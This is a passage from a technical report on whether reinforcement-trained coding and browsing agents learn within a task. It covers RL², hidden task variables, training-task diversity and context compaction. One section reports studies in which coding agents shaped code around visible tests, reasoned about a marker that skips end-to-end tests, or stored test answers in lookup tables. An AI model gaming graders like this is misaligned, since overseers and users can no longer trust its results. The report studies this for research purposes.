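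The agent's inputs were first-person camera images, its previous action and its previous reward. During training it had between one and six attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Memory carried over from one attempt to the next, as in the mazes of Duan and colleagues. (Bauer and colleagues call each attempt a trial and the whole series an episode, while this report uses the two terms the other way round.) The main version had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion.

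Bauer and colleagues then tested it with fixed weights on 1,000 new tasks from the same family. They compared its reward on the last attempt across series of different lengths, so a higher score in longer series means the agent had used its earlier attempts. Its performance improved on more than 80% of the tasks. On the first attempt it did as well as an agent that had only ever had one attempt per task, so training for adaptation had not made its first attempts worse.

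In one task the agent had to find which pair of objects to combine, and choosing a wrong pair made both objects disappear. Given one or two attempts, it tried combinations and reached either the solution or a dead end. Given more attempts, it collected the right objects and became faster. With eight, it performed nearly as well as an agent whose weights the researchers had further trained on the test tasks.

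On 30 hand-designed tasks, the agent improved at least as quickly as human players over the first few attempts. The comparison slightly favours the agent, since the players reported a lag in the controls. The agent failed at some tasks that humans solved, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever happens in the training tasks. The agent could learn within tasks from an enormous family, but the range of that family still limited what it could learn.

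The researchers also changed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered:

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Memory | A plain recurrent network of equal size failed to adapt. Letting it look back at stored past states recovered most of the transformer's performance. |
| Choice of training tasks | Selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked far better than drawing them at random. |
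| Number of training tasks | A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, especially for a larger model. |
| Number of attempts | Agents trained on up to 6 attempts stopped improving after 13. Training on up to 24 attempts, with a longer memory, allowed them to continue. |
| Help from a smaller trained agent | Without this help early in training, a large model did worse than a small one. With it, the large model did better. |

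These comparisons mostly used one training run per setup, because Bauer and colleagues had seen little variation between runs. Even so, the differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that default conditions are enough. The plain recurrent network had a memory, and the agent with randomly sampled tasks drew them from a vast distribution, so both nominally met the conditions. Yet the recurrent network did not adapt, and the agent with randomly sampled tasks adapted much less.

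More attempts in training improved the agent's later performance even when its memory stayed the same. Lengthening its memory without adding attempts did not, because the agent had never learned in training to use the extra capacity. This suggests that enlarging a language model's context window may do little for inner learning unless training includes tasks in which earlier observations help.

Training failed in Alchemy but succeeded in the Adaptive Agent's world, although both environments have many hidden rules. The two projects differed in scale, choice of tasks, outer algorithm and much else, so the comparison cannot show which difference was decisive.

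### From inner learning to planning

Conjecture wrote its post because it worries about the safety of agents that have learned to search or plan, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* discusses. It gives three reasons to think that larger RL² agents will learn to do this, but it does not regard inner learning itself as the danger.

The first piece of evidence is behavioural. In 2019, Guez and colleagues reported that some reinforcement-learning agents act as if they were planning, although the agents' design only weakly encourages planning. Conjecture considers this weak evidence until someone finds a planning algorithm inside such a network. It also draws a more speculative analogy with the brain, where the prefrontal cortex may implement RL² and is also central to human planning.

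Conjecture finds its theoretical argument the most convincing of its three reasons, though it describes all three as "only weak indications". Ortega and colleagues' formula averages over the possible values of the hidden variable. An agent might approximate this average by sampling a few likely versions of the world, predicting the consequences of its actions in each, and choosing the action that works best across all of them, which would amount to planning. Conjecture adds that the agent might instead learn shortcuts that approximate the whole average at once.

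The theoretical argument is weaker than it looks because the formula describes which actions a network should take, not how it should compute them. On the two-armed bandit, a network can choose those actions by keeping a single running count. The Bayes-optimal policy for learning from reward is a better reason to expect planning, because it takes later choices into account, but a network could still store the resulting actions as habits instead of planning.

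### The ingredients in a typical agentic training run

Coding and browsing agents train under conditions that at first sight resemble the four ingredients. The table adds a fifth condition, the incentive to adapt, and lists a question about each.

| Condition | What a typical training run provides | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Observations that correlate with reward | Command output, error messages and results of visible tests; the score itself comes after the last token | How much do these observations reveal about the final score? |
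| Observations that correlate with past actions | The agent's own commands, each followed by its output | Can the agent tell which action caused a result? |
| Persistent memory | The context window and any files the agent writes | What remains available when the context fills up or an attempt ends? |
| A distribution of tasks | Many software projects, websites and tools | Do the tasks differ in hidden facts that change the best action? |
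| An incentive to adapt | One score per attempt, with a fresh start for each rollout | Does finding something out pay off before the attempt ends? |

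## What the agent observes during a task, and how far it reveals reward

In RL², the reward is one of the network's inputs. In Duan and colleagues' maze experiment, the reward was +1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for each step and −0.001 for hitting a wall, so the network received a reward value after every step.

A language-model agent has its past actions and their results in its context, but usually not the reward. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes training an agent together with a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward a run will earn. The agent receives only the interaction so far, such as tool outputs, file excerpts and summaries of earlier turns. The critic may also receive the final pass or fail, the unit-test results and even later turns of the same run. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to adjust the agent's weights, and the developers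 discard the critic after training.

An agent that doesn't observe reward during a task could still have an inner learning algorithm. Conjecture requires only observations that correlate with reward, and agents may have many of these. How well these observations predict the final score depends on the kind of task.

### Coding with hidden tests

A coding agent sees the output after each command, but its score comes from hidden tests that run at the end. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes this as common practice and names Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models trained with such feedback. The coding-software company Cursor also gives the reward after the run, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), and expects a strong agent to write its own tests along the way.

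The result of such a test is evidence about the score. Suppose that a test the agent has written passes with probability 0.9 if its solution is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, and that the agent starts from even odds. After a pass,

P(right | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75,

and after a failure,

P(right | fail) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125.

Rerunning a deterministic test on the same code gives no new information. A second pass raises the probability to 0.9 only if it comes from a new test whose errors are independent of the first test's.

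The agent can profit from this without ever seeing its score. Say that it submits after a pass and writes a fresh solution after a failure, and that the fresh solution again has an even chance of being right. It then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 if it ignores the test. The gain from experience is 0.15, and the outcome reward favours the agent that reacts to its tests. Everything depends on how differently the test behaves on right and wrong solutions:

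| Chance of passing if right / if wrong | P(right) after a pass | P(right) after a failure | Success with one fresh try after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 / 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Real tests seem to fall towards the upper part of this table. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models and scored the agents' intermediate code with the hidden tests. These were evaluation runs, but the set-up resembles training. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent had seen its own tests pass. Qwen3.6-27B's code was right 72% of the time when the agent had run the test file that the hidden tests belong to, and 60% of the time when it had run other tests from the project.

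A run with a passing test was hardly more likely to succeed than an average run. A passing test had a 70% chance of being right, while the same model's final code passed the hidden tests in 66 to 75% of all runs with the simpler of two agent programs, depending on the set of tasks. The 70% is therefore less informative than the 75% in the example, which started from even odds. The comparison with the average run is rough, because the detector missed many of the checks that agents wrote as their own scripts, and the runs with a detected pass covered a different mix of tasks.

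In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) took every check that GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit, across 110 repair tasks, and reran it on the original faulty code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46% also passed on the faulty code, so they gave no evidence that the bug was gone. For example, a check might confirm that a date function returns text when the bug is about the order of day and month. In about a quarter of ordinary runs, the agent submitted its work supported only by checks of this kind.

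Xu and Wu then gave the agent better evidence by telling it, after a passing check, whether the check would also have passed on the faulty code. The share of runs that ended without any relevant passing check was 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when the agent received only a general reminder to think about its evidence. The agent evidently used the message to choose better checks, but this did not detectably increase the rate of correct repairs, which was 66.8% compared with 66.0% with the reminder.

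Some hidden requirements do not affect the feedback. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) gave models visible tests and let them revise their code after failures. For one model on one benchmark, all 55 first answers passed the visible tests, so the model revised none of them. Five of those answers failed the hidden tests, and more rounds of feedback would not have helped.

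Training can also teach agents to produce more informative observations. *ExecCritic* rewards its test-writing agent for tests that fail on the faulty code and pass on the developers' repair, and for how accurately those tests separate good candidate repairs from bad ones. In the example, this widens the gap between 0.9 and 0.3.

### Browsing for a checkable answer

A browsing agent answers a question by searching the web, and a grader compares its final answer with a stored reference answer. After each action the agent sees search results or the text of a page, but it normally can't tell from these whether its answer is right. By contrast, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls software an ideal testbed for agentic reinforcement learning because compilers, unit tests and execution traces supply automatic signals.

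A question might ask what year the architect of a small town's first railway station died. If the agent finds a page that gives the year as 1912, that is evidence for the answer. A second page with the same date adds further evidence if its writer consulted the records independently, but almost no evidence if the writer copied the first page, because any mistake in the first would appear in both. The agent has to judge how the sources are related, and the reward never enters its context to correct a wrong judgement.

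Questions with several conditions give the agent better feedback. If the question asks for an architect who designed the station, trained as a carpenter and died abroad, the agent can check each candidate against each condition. A page showing that a candidate died at home rules him out, as a failing test rules out a bug fix. An answer that meets all three conditions will probably score well, although the stored answer may be out of date or the grader may reject an unusual spelling.

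How informative the observations are thus depends largely on how the developers wrote the question. The agent's actions determine which page it sees, so observations correlate with past actions. But unlike in coding, its actions usually leave the environment unchanged, so it can look for evidence but can't edit something and see what happens.

### Tool use against a simulated service

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a system for building simulated services, which are programs that imitate something like a calendar or an online shop. Each service comes with a formal description of the requests it accepts and a set of prepared records. The tasks that start from real business requests have success criteria that a machine can check.

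Suppose a user asks the agent to move Thursday's meeting with a supplier to the afternoon. The agent sends a request, and the service replies that it has moved booking 17 to 15:00. The reply shows that the service accepted the request, but not that booking 17 was the right meeting. The agent can find that out by reading the calendar. Observations in such tasks can therefore be very informative about reward, since a check on the final records may test exactly the facts that the agent can look up. The agent is then mostly uncertain about what the user meant and what else the check requires, such as leaving all other bookings unchanged.

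How well an agent can predict its reward from an observation depends on the scoring rule. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trains agents that write code, see the result of running it after each action, and are tested with unit tests at the end. It distinguishes a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed from a reward given only if all of them pass. An agent that has confirmed nine of ten requirements can expect a high score under the fractional rule, but under the all-or-nothing rule it knows little about its score until it has checked the tenth.

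Simulated environments also produce errors. KAT-Coder's developers audited early training runs and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the agent. In the worst cases, one fault gave the agent empty observations for around 40 steps. Separately, faulty settings made the verifier return wrong results on 6–7% of samples. Repairs brought the overall rate of sandbox errors below 2%. Such faults make observations depend less on the agent's actions and reveal less about its score.

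### Why an error message can be worth more than a score

A score of 0 or 1 can at best halve a list of equally likely explanations. If a fault could be in any of 64 files, an agent that sees only such scores needs at least six of them to find the right file. A single error message can name the file, and may also give the line and the expected and actual values.

This changes what the inner process has to do. A bandit player learns which arm is good by counting payouts, which don't show why the arm paid. A coding agent can reason from a message to its cause, and from the cause to a repair it has never tried. In the library that reads its settings in reverse order, printing the settings once may reveal the problem, whereas an agent that saw only scores would have to try one order after another. This looks more like diagnosis than reward-driven learning, but it still satisfies the definition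 of inner learning if the agent finds out something about this particular library and acts better because of it.

Agents seem to look for information about why code fails as well as whether it passes. Xu and Wu cite an analysis of six models which found that most checks during repair printed values for the model to inspect rather than testing for a pass or a fail. An error message lowers the chance that the current code is right, but it may raise the chance that the final code will be, so how favourable the message looks is a poor measure of its value to the agent.

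To diagnose a failure, the agent must understand the failure message, and much of that understanding presumably comes from pretraining. Diagnosis can also go wrong when the agent wrote the test. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that a test with a mistaken expectation can misdirect the whole repair. The agent then learns something false about the program, even though the failure message is clear.

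The content of observations also affects outer learning. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models on visual puzzles and games with three reinforcement-learning algorithms. Adding written captions to the images improved learning in every environment tested, and leaving out the game's rules sometimes prevented learning altogether. These changes mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The experiment measured how well training went but did not test whether the trained models adapted within a task.

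### The scoring rule as a hidden variable

An agent may also be uncertain about how its work will be scored. Composer 2's reward includes terms for coding style and communication, a penalty for unfinished to-do items, and a penalty on run length that rises steeply at first and then more slowly. KAT-Coder's reward gives failed runs some credit for finding the right files and passing some of the tests.

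If the same scoring rule applies to every task, the agent has nothing to infer, because training can build in the habit of finishing to-do lists. The rule becomes a hidden task variable when it differs between tasks, the agent is not told which one applies, and the best action depends on it. Suppose an agent has met eight of ten requirements and is considering a rewrite that has a 30% chance of meeting all ten and otherwise meets only four. If the score is the fraction of requirements met, the rewrite is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 on average, so the agent should keep its present work, which scores 0.8. If only a complete solution counts, the present work scores 0 and the rewrite is worth 0.3 on average, so the agent should attempt the rewrite.

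Scoring varies between tasks in some training environments. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to design web pages. The agent can run a checker that covers a changing selection of measures with lenient thresholds. Hidden graders apply all the measures, with thresholds that depend on the assignment, and also use judges' opinions. The developers track the average visible score minus the average hidden score on the measures that both cover. If this gap grows, the agent is adapting to the visible checks instead of the intended standard.

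*The Verification Horizon* (2026) provides direct evidence that agents reason about scorers. It lists cases in which coding agents considered hidden tests or how the grader worked when deciding on their final code. One agent, working on a date library, noticed which settings the visible tests used and shaped the program's logic around them. Another reasoned about a marker in the testing software that can make it skip end-to-end tests, which test the program as a whole.

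Such reasoning can be legitimate, since visible tests often show what the user wants. Failing hidden tests doesn't prove bad intent either. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts a solution as gaming the score only if it does something like copying expected values from the visible tests. The risk of gaming seems to grow with larger tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between visible and hidden test results widens as tasks become more complex, and that some agents stored the answers to visible tests in a lookup table.

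An agent that never sees its score cannot test its guesses about how the grader works. It has to rely on cues whose meaning it learned in earlier training, such as the style of the visible tests. This is closer to recognising a familiar kind of grader than to working out a new one. If the agent saw its score before another attempt, it could test its guesses, provided the model can use a reward in its context.

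### How far the two ingredients are present

In almost every task, the agent receives observations that correlate with its past actions. Its context contains its commands next to their results, which is as much as the 2016 networks received. The agent cannot always identify a cause from this correlation. If it edits three files before running a test and the test fails, it cannot tell which edit was responsible, but it can choose to make one change at a time. KAT-Coder's developers also add missing dependencies, temporary command failures and noisy logs to some of their training data, so the model has to work out whether its own edit or the environment caused a failure.

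Observations that correlate with reward are also common, but the strength of the correlation varies much more. It is potentially strongest when the agent can inspect the same facts that the scorer checks, as in some simulated services. It is weaker in coding, where many passing tests have no bearing on the bug, and often weakest in browsing, where the agent may have only the agreement between sources as evidence. The lack of a visible reward is not a serious obstacle to inner learning in any of the three settings, because text can reveal the facts that determine the best action. But it does make the agent unlikely to learn within a single attempt by trying actions and following the rewards, as Duan and colleagues' bandit players did.

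## Hidden differences between task instances in the training mixture

A training mixture can cover thousands of projects and websites and still give an agent no extra reward for adapting within a task. If each prompt contains everything that affects the best action, a fixed policy that follows the prompt does as well as one that learns during the task.

### The value of adapting

The *value of adapting* measures the incentive to adapt:

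V = J(best policy that uses its whole history) − J(best policy that ignores what it learns during the task),

where J is the average return over the tasks. V describes the tasks, whereas the gain from experience, G_k, describes a particular agent. An agent that never adapts has a gain of zero even where V is large.

Suppose a booking tool numbers the days of the week from Sunday in half of all tasks and from Monday in the other half, and the prompt does not indicate which. An agent that always assumes Sunday succeeds half the time, so its average reward is 0.5. If it instead starts by looking up a date whose weekday it knows, it learns the numbering and always succeeds, but the lookup reduces its reward by 0.05. It then earns 0.95, so V = 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

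If only one task in ten contains such a variable, the average over the mixture is 0.045. Even this assumes that the agent can tell from the prompt when to run the test. If it can't, it has to pay for the test in the other nine tasks as well, and the benefit disappears:

0.1 × 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.

How much a test lowers the reward therefore matters a great deal when hidden variables are rare. A test lowers it by almost nothing if only the final result counts, but by more if training also rewards brevity, as with Composer 2's penalty on run length. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from Xiaomi, describes a grader that compares solutions to the same task and steers the model toward shorter ones. Such pressure could teach a model to skip tests that only occasionally help.

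The agent can still learn to handle a rare variable, because tasks on which every rollout gets the same score don't contribute to the update. Suppose the reward depends only on the result, and the agent already solves the other nine tasks every time. The update then depends entirely on the tenth. All rollouts in its group face the same numbering, so the update favours whichever guess was right. The next booking task may have the opposite numbering, so over many tasks the updates toward each guess cancel out. A rollout that tests the numbering first succeeds in both cases, so the updates toward testing add up.

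This works only if the agent keeps meeting new cases. If the same five booking tools recur throughout training under recognisable names, the weights can store each tool's numbering, and the agent no longer has to work it out during the task.

### What an agent can find out, and how

By this definition nearly every coding task has a large V, since an agent that ignores what it reads in the files can hardly repair them. This is a low bar for inner learning. It is more informative to ask how far success rises when the agent can use what it reads, how much further when it can also run one test, and how much further again when it can test repeatedly. Most kinds of hidden variable in agentic tasks can fall into any of these groups, depending on the case:

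| Hidden variable | Reading settles it | One test settles it | Only repeated tests settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository conventions | Neighbouring code shows how the project names its functions | The project's style checker rejects or accepts a sample | A reviewer's unwritten standards emerge over several rejected changes |
| Undocumented tool behaviour | The tool's source code is available | A request with a known answer shows whether a date range includes its last day | Many calls show how often a service fails and whether waiting helps |
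| Site layout | A menu lists the sections | A click shows where an ambiguous button leads | Several queries show which wording a site's search engine handles well |
| User preferences | An earlier message mentions them | The user answers a question | The user can't describe them but reacts to drafts |

The last column is closest to the bandit experiments, and the incentive there is often weak. Suppose that a test of the booking tool gives the right numbering only 70% of the time, and each test carries a penalty of 0.05. Testing once then gives an expected reward of 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. The best rule is to keep testing until one answer leads by two, which takes 3.4 tests on average and gives the right answer 84% of the time, for an expected reward of about 0.67. Because learning from repeated tests adds only 0.02, a training run may never get beyond testing once.

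An unstated rule is not a hidden task variable if it is the same in every task. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies ALFWorld, a text simulation of households in which an agent must stand in front of an object before using it and can't hold two objects at once. ALFWorld does not state these rules and often responds to an invalid action only with "Nothing happened". But the rules don't change between tasks, so reinforcement learning can build them into the weights. A model with 7 billion parameters that had trained on ALFWorld and a second simulator scored 97.8 out of 100 on ALFWorld, but 50.6 on BabyAI, a simulator it had not trained on.

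Chen and colleagues then added a second model, the thinker, which reads the history after every six steps, guesses the rule behind recent failures and proposes a new plan. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the acting model made progress after its advice. The thinker raised the BabyAI score to 60.3, so the acting model had evidently not learned to make full use of its own failures in an unfamiliar world. But some of the improvement may come from better planning, since the thinker also summarises progress and revises the plan.

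### What developers disclose about their mixtures

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) breaks its agentic training tasks down by type. The last column below is an interpretation of its task descriptions.

| Type | Tasks | Environment | Prompts | What the agent mainly has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Generated | An obscure fact and whether the sources support it |
| Coding | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from the internet | Where the fault lies and how the project works |
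| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from the internet | The results of calculations |
| General | 4,417 | Generated | Generated | The entries in a database |

The search questions are about little-known people, places and things, so the agent will rarely know the answer from pretraining. It has to learn the answer during the task, but it does so by reading.

The general tasks come from 1,827 environments that an agent built automatically. In the published example, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without visiting any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant twice. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan and both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0. The prompt states all these rules, and the tools have names such as "get all hotels by city". The agent has to look up prices and ratings, but it doesn't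 have to discover any rules.

The task is still hard because so many combinations are possible. An earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% of a sample of 50 general tasks, and the best closed model solved 62%. DeepSeek's developers selected tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check, but a model may gain nothing from experimenting in such a task.

Reports from 2026 give larger totals, but in different units. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes 150,000 search tasks, 50,000 general tasks and more than 100,000 coding tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 coding environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. *Tmax* (2026) introduces 13,565 generated environments for command-line agents, with explicit control over their difficulty and diversity. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) mentions only 21 environments and 37 datasets, but an environment in that report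 can be a whole category of work, such as conversational tool use.

Models also differ in how many domains they train on at once. At each step, *MiMo-V2.6* draws 1,568 prompts from coding, professional work, visual design and cybersecurity, and runs each one 16 times. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) likewise combines command-line work, office tasks, software engineering, search, mathematics and chat in a single stage. *DeepSeek-V4* instead trains separate specialists and then teaches one model to imitate them. A specialist never has to work out which domain it is in, so any incentive to adapt must come from differences within its own domain.

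### How developers remove hidden requirements

Developers put a lot of work into making their prompts complete. *DeepSeek-V3.2* required its coding tasks to include a reasonable description of the issue, and *GLM-5* filtered its tasks for high-quality issue statements. *MiMo-V2.6* used a language model to rewrite insufficient issue descriptions, and revised or removed tests that enforced requirements missing from the specification.

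If a hidden test requires a particular function name that appears nowhere in the project, the agent cannot discover it by investigating, so the test only adds noise to the reward and does not increase V. But if the prompt omits a convention that all the neighbouring code follows, a test for that convention rewards the agent for looking, and removing the test removes this reward. A rule that deletes every requirement missing from the written specification would remove both tests.

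The cybersecurity tasks in *MiMo-V2.6* show that a complete prompt can still leave the agent much to discover. The agent has to construct an input that triggers a known bug. The prompt names the exact type of bug and the function in which the program must crash, so the agent knows what counts as success. An older benchmark, CyberGym, often describes the bug only in broad terms. *MiMo-V2.6* also gives the agent the compiled program, which CyberGym withholds, so the agent can run it in a debugger and see what each input does to memory. An agent that can learn from its failed inputs should do better on these tasks than one that only reads the source code.

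In the same report, agents for professional work train on local imitations of business software. The available files and tools vary between scenarios, and the imitations reproduce error messages as well as normal output. Each rollout starts from a fixed initial state, which makes results reproducible but also keeps the hidden facts of a task the same every time it is used. A model trained on the same task often enough could therefore memorise them.

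Task instances can also differ in their *harness*, the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools and manages its context. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that developers have increased the variety of tasks and environments but often kept the harness fixed. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *MiMo-V2.6* both vary the harness, and *MiMo-V2.6* does so by recombining simple versions of the instructions, tools and context management. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) instead keeps the tools for its financial research agent identical across fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and evaluation to avoid a mismatch.

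Varying the harness creates a hidden variable only if the agent isn't told about the difference. The agent can learn about a new list of tools by reading the prompt carefully, but it has to work out from the results whether a harness silently cuts off long outputs.

### How many tasks does general learning take?

Even if tasks contain hidden variables, a network can memorise its training cases. Kirsch et al. and Raventós et al. studied this in small transformers trained from scratch to make predictions, without reinforcement learning.

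*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) created tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, the researchers scrambled the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffled the labels, so that "3" might stand for images of a seven. The transformer saw a series of images with their labels and had to label the next one. The researchers measured learning within the task by comparing the transformer's accuracy at the start and end of the series.

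With few training tasks, the network memorised them all, so it did well on them from the first image and did not improve with further examples. With more tasks, it improved as it saw more examples, but only on tasks from training, so it was using the examples to identify which known task it faced. With even more tasks, it also improved on new ones, including tasks built from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. This required at least 8,192 training tasks and a large enough network.

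*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem for which the ideal behaviour can be calculated. Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with an input x and a target y = w·x plus noise, and has to predict the next target. During training, w comes from a fixed set of M lists.

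A network that has fully adjusted to this set should estimate w by averaging over the known possibilities,

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The weight p_i is large if w_i fits the examples so far. This is the same kind of average as in Ortega and colleagues' formula, and it amounts to task recognition. A learner prepared for any w should use ridge regression instead, a standard method that calculates w directly from the examples:

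ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs, y the targets, and I is the identity matrix.

Up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first formula and failed on new tasks. With more tasks it moved toward ridge regression. The effect of training longer on the same tasks changed at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 and 33,000). Below the threshold, longer training made the transformer better at recognising the training tasks and worse at anything else, while above it, longer training brought the transformer closer to ridge regression.

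The first formula is optimal for the training tasks, so the networks above the threshold could learn new tasks only because they had not reached that optimum. This complicates the Bayesian account, in which perfect training on a finite set of tasks produces a network that perfectly recognises the tasks in that set. General learning appeared when the set was too large for the network to exploit fully.

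Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold rose with the number of dimensions and the size of the network, and fell when they penalised large weights more strongly. For a smaller transformer, it was around 2,900 tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes four phases instead of two or three. It attributes one boundary between phases to competition between solutions during training, and another to the capacity of an internal component that recognises tasks.

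DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks are not comparable with Raventós and colleagues' threshold of 16,000. Each task in that study had its own value of the hidden variable, whereas thousands of bug reports may come from projects with the same conventions. Language models are also far larger than the transformers in that study and begin reinforcement learning with extensive knowledge from pretraining. Even so, they too may learn to recognise their training tasks without learning to handle new ones.

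### Variety in agentic training

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested variety in language-model agents directly. They trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics with code, software engineering, web browsing and app use, and changed one aspect of the training data at a time. They measured loss as −log of the success rate on held-out tasks and fitted

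L = K · D^(−α) + L∞,

where D is the amount of variety and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. A larger exponent α means a faster improvement. Doubling D multiplies the removable part of the loss by 2^(−α), which gives the last column:

| What increases | Exponent α | Cut in removable loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds (repositories, apps, websites) | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structure (tool interfaces, rules of the environment, graders) | 0.28 | 18% |
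| Tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Rollouts per task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Content only (random seeds, starting states) | 0.07 | 5% |

In software engineering, He and colleagues kept the number of environments at 64 but replaced 64 variants of one repository with eight variants each of eight repositories. The success rate on unseen repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. In mathematics with code, adding tasks brought almost no benefit when there were few environments. The exponents depend on the set-up, and He and colleagues claim only that their ranking is stable.

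Two explanations fit this order equally well. Variety may force a model to adapt, since a new repository is more likely to bring new conventions than a new random seed. Or variety may give the model better fixed habits. For example, a model trained on one repository may rely on that project's folder structure, while a model trained on eight may always search for the right folder first. Both explanations predict higher success on new repositories. The experiment did not remove informative feedback during the task, so its results can't distinguish between them.

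Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in visual puzzles and games. Training on categories that involved diverse skills transferred broadly, while narrow training sometimes made a model worse at other tasks. Hiding more information, such as the rules of a game, increases what an agent could gain by adapting, but it can also make success so rare that training has nothing to reinforce.

### What task counts cannot settle

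The published figures show that developers train on many tasks and a growing range of environments. They don't give V, because a count of tasks doesn't show how many contain an unstated fact that changes the best action, whether the agent can discover that fact in time, or whether such facts vary from task to task. Filtering out tasks that a model always solves or always fails can also greatly change the share of tasks with hidden variables.

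Outside researchers could measure how much the hidden facts matter in the environments that developers have released, including those from *Tmax*, most of those from *Nemotron 3 Super* and a selection from *MiMo-V2.6*. On a sample of tasks, they could give one group of agents the relevant hidden facts at the start, a second group the usual prompt, and a third the usual prompt with the results of its tests withheld. If all three groups did equally well, the hidden facts would hardly matter to these agents. If the first group did much better than the third, the facts would matter, and the second group's results would show how much of that gap agents close by discovering the facts themselves.

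## Context windows, compaction and external notes as memory

An agent that works out a hidden fact about its task benefits only if it still has that fact when it needs it. The 2016 networks kept such facts in a hidden state. A language-model agent can keep them in the transcript of its session, in a summary of that transcript, or in files. For each, we need to know what it preserves and whether training can improve the choice of what to store.

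### Four kinds of memory

| Memory | What it keeps | What it loses | Does outer learning shape what it stores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | A fixed set of numbers, updated at every step | Whatever later updates overwrite | Yes, training adjusts the update rule itself |
| Full transcript | Every command and output, word for word | Nothing until the window is full | Only through what the agent writes and which outputs it asks for |
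| Compacted summary | Usually one to several thousand tokens of text | Every detail the summary omits | Only if training rewards the summary's tokens |
| Files and notes | Whatever the agent wrote, exactly | Anything it never wrote down or never reopens | Yes, through the commands that write and read them |

*ACM* (2026) compares ways of managing context. In its baseline, the prompt contains the full transcript, and the run ends when the agent answers or reaches 128,000 tokens. Training has little influence on what this memory contains, but it can change how well the agent uses it.

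A recurrent state consists of numbers, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each of them would have affected later actions. It can't do this for a written summary, which is made of separate words, so it has to sample different summaries and see which ones lead to higher scores. *Memo* (2025) combines the two by training embodied agents, such as simulated robots, to compress each stretch of experience into a few summary tokens that are vectors instead of words. The agent can later use information about that stretch only through these vectors, and reinforcement learning trains the whole process end to end.

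### How the final reward trains a summary

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe the procedure for coding agents:

1. The agent works until fewer than about 10,000 tokens of its window remain.
2. The software adds a request for a summary, and the same model that has been doing the task writes one.
3. The software discards the old history. The new context contains the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns in full.
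4. The agent continues from there. It can compact its context up to three times.
5. The software scores the final result, and this score counts for every part of the run, including the summaries.

The tokens of a summary are therefore actions like any others. Suppose four rollouts on the date bug each fill the window once. The first and fourth summaries mention that a second file also parses dates, and these rollouts succeed. The other two summaries omit this, and in those rollouts the agent submits an incomplete fix. GRPO gives the tokens in the first and fourth summaries an advantage of +0.5 and those in the other two −0.5. The update makes the model more likely to mention the second file in similar situations. Over many tasks, the model may learn to record every place where a bug could be.

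Li and colleagues deliberately left out a separate reward for summary quality, because a hand-made measure might not reflect which details the agent will need. This means nobody has to specify what a good summary contains, but it also makes the training signal noisy, because an irrelevant sentence in a successful run's summary is reinforced as much as a useful one.

Training processes the parts of a run separately, which creates a problem with timing. If the final reward appears at the end of every part, an early summary looks as if it had come just before the finish. Li and colleagues therefore shrink the advantage of each token in part s:

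Â = (γλ)^N · A,

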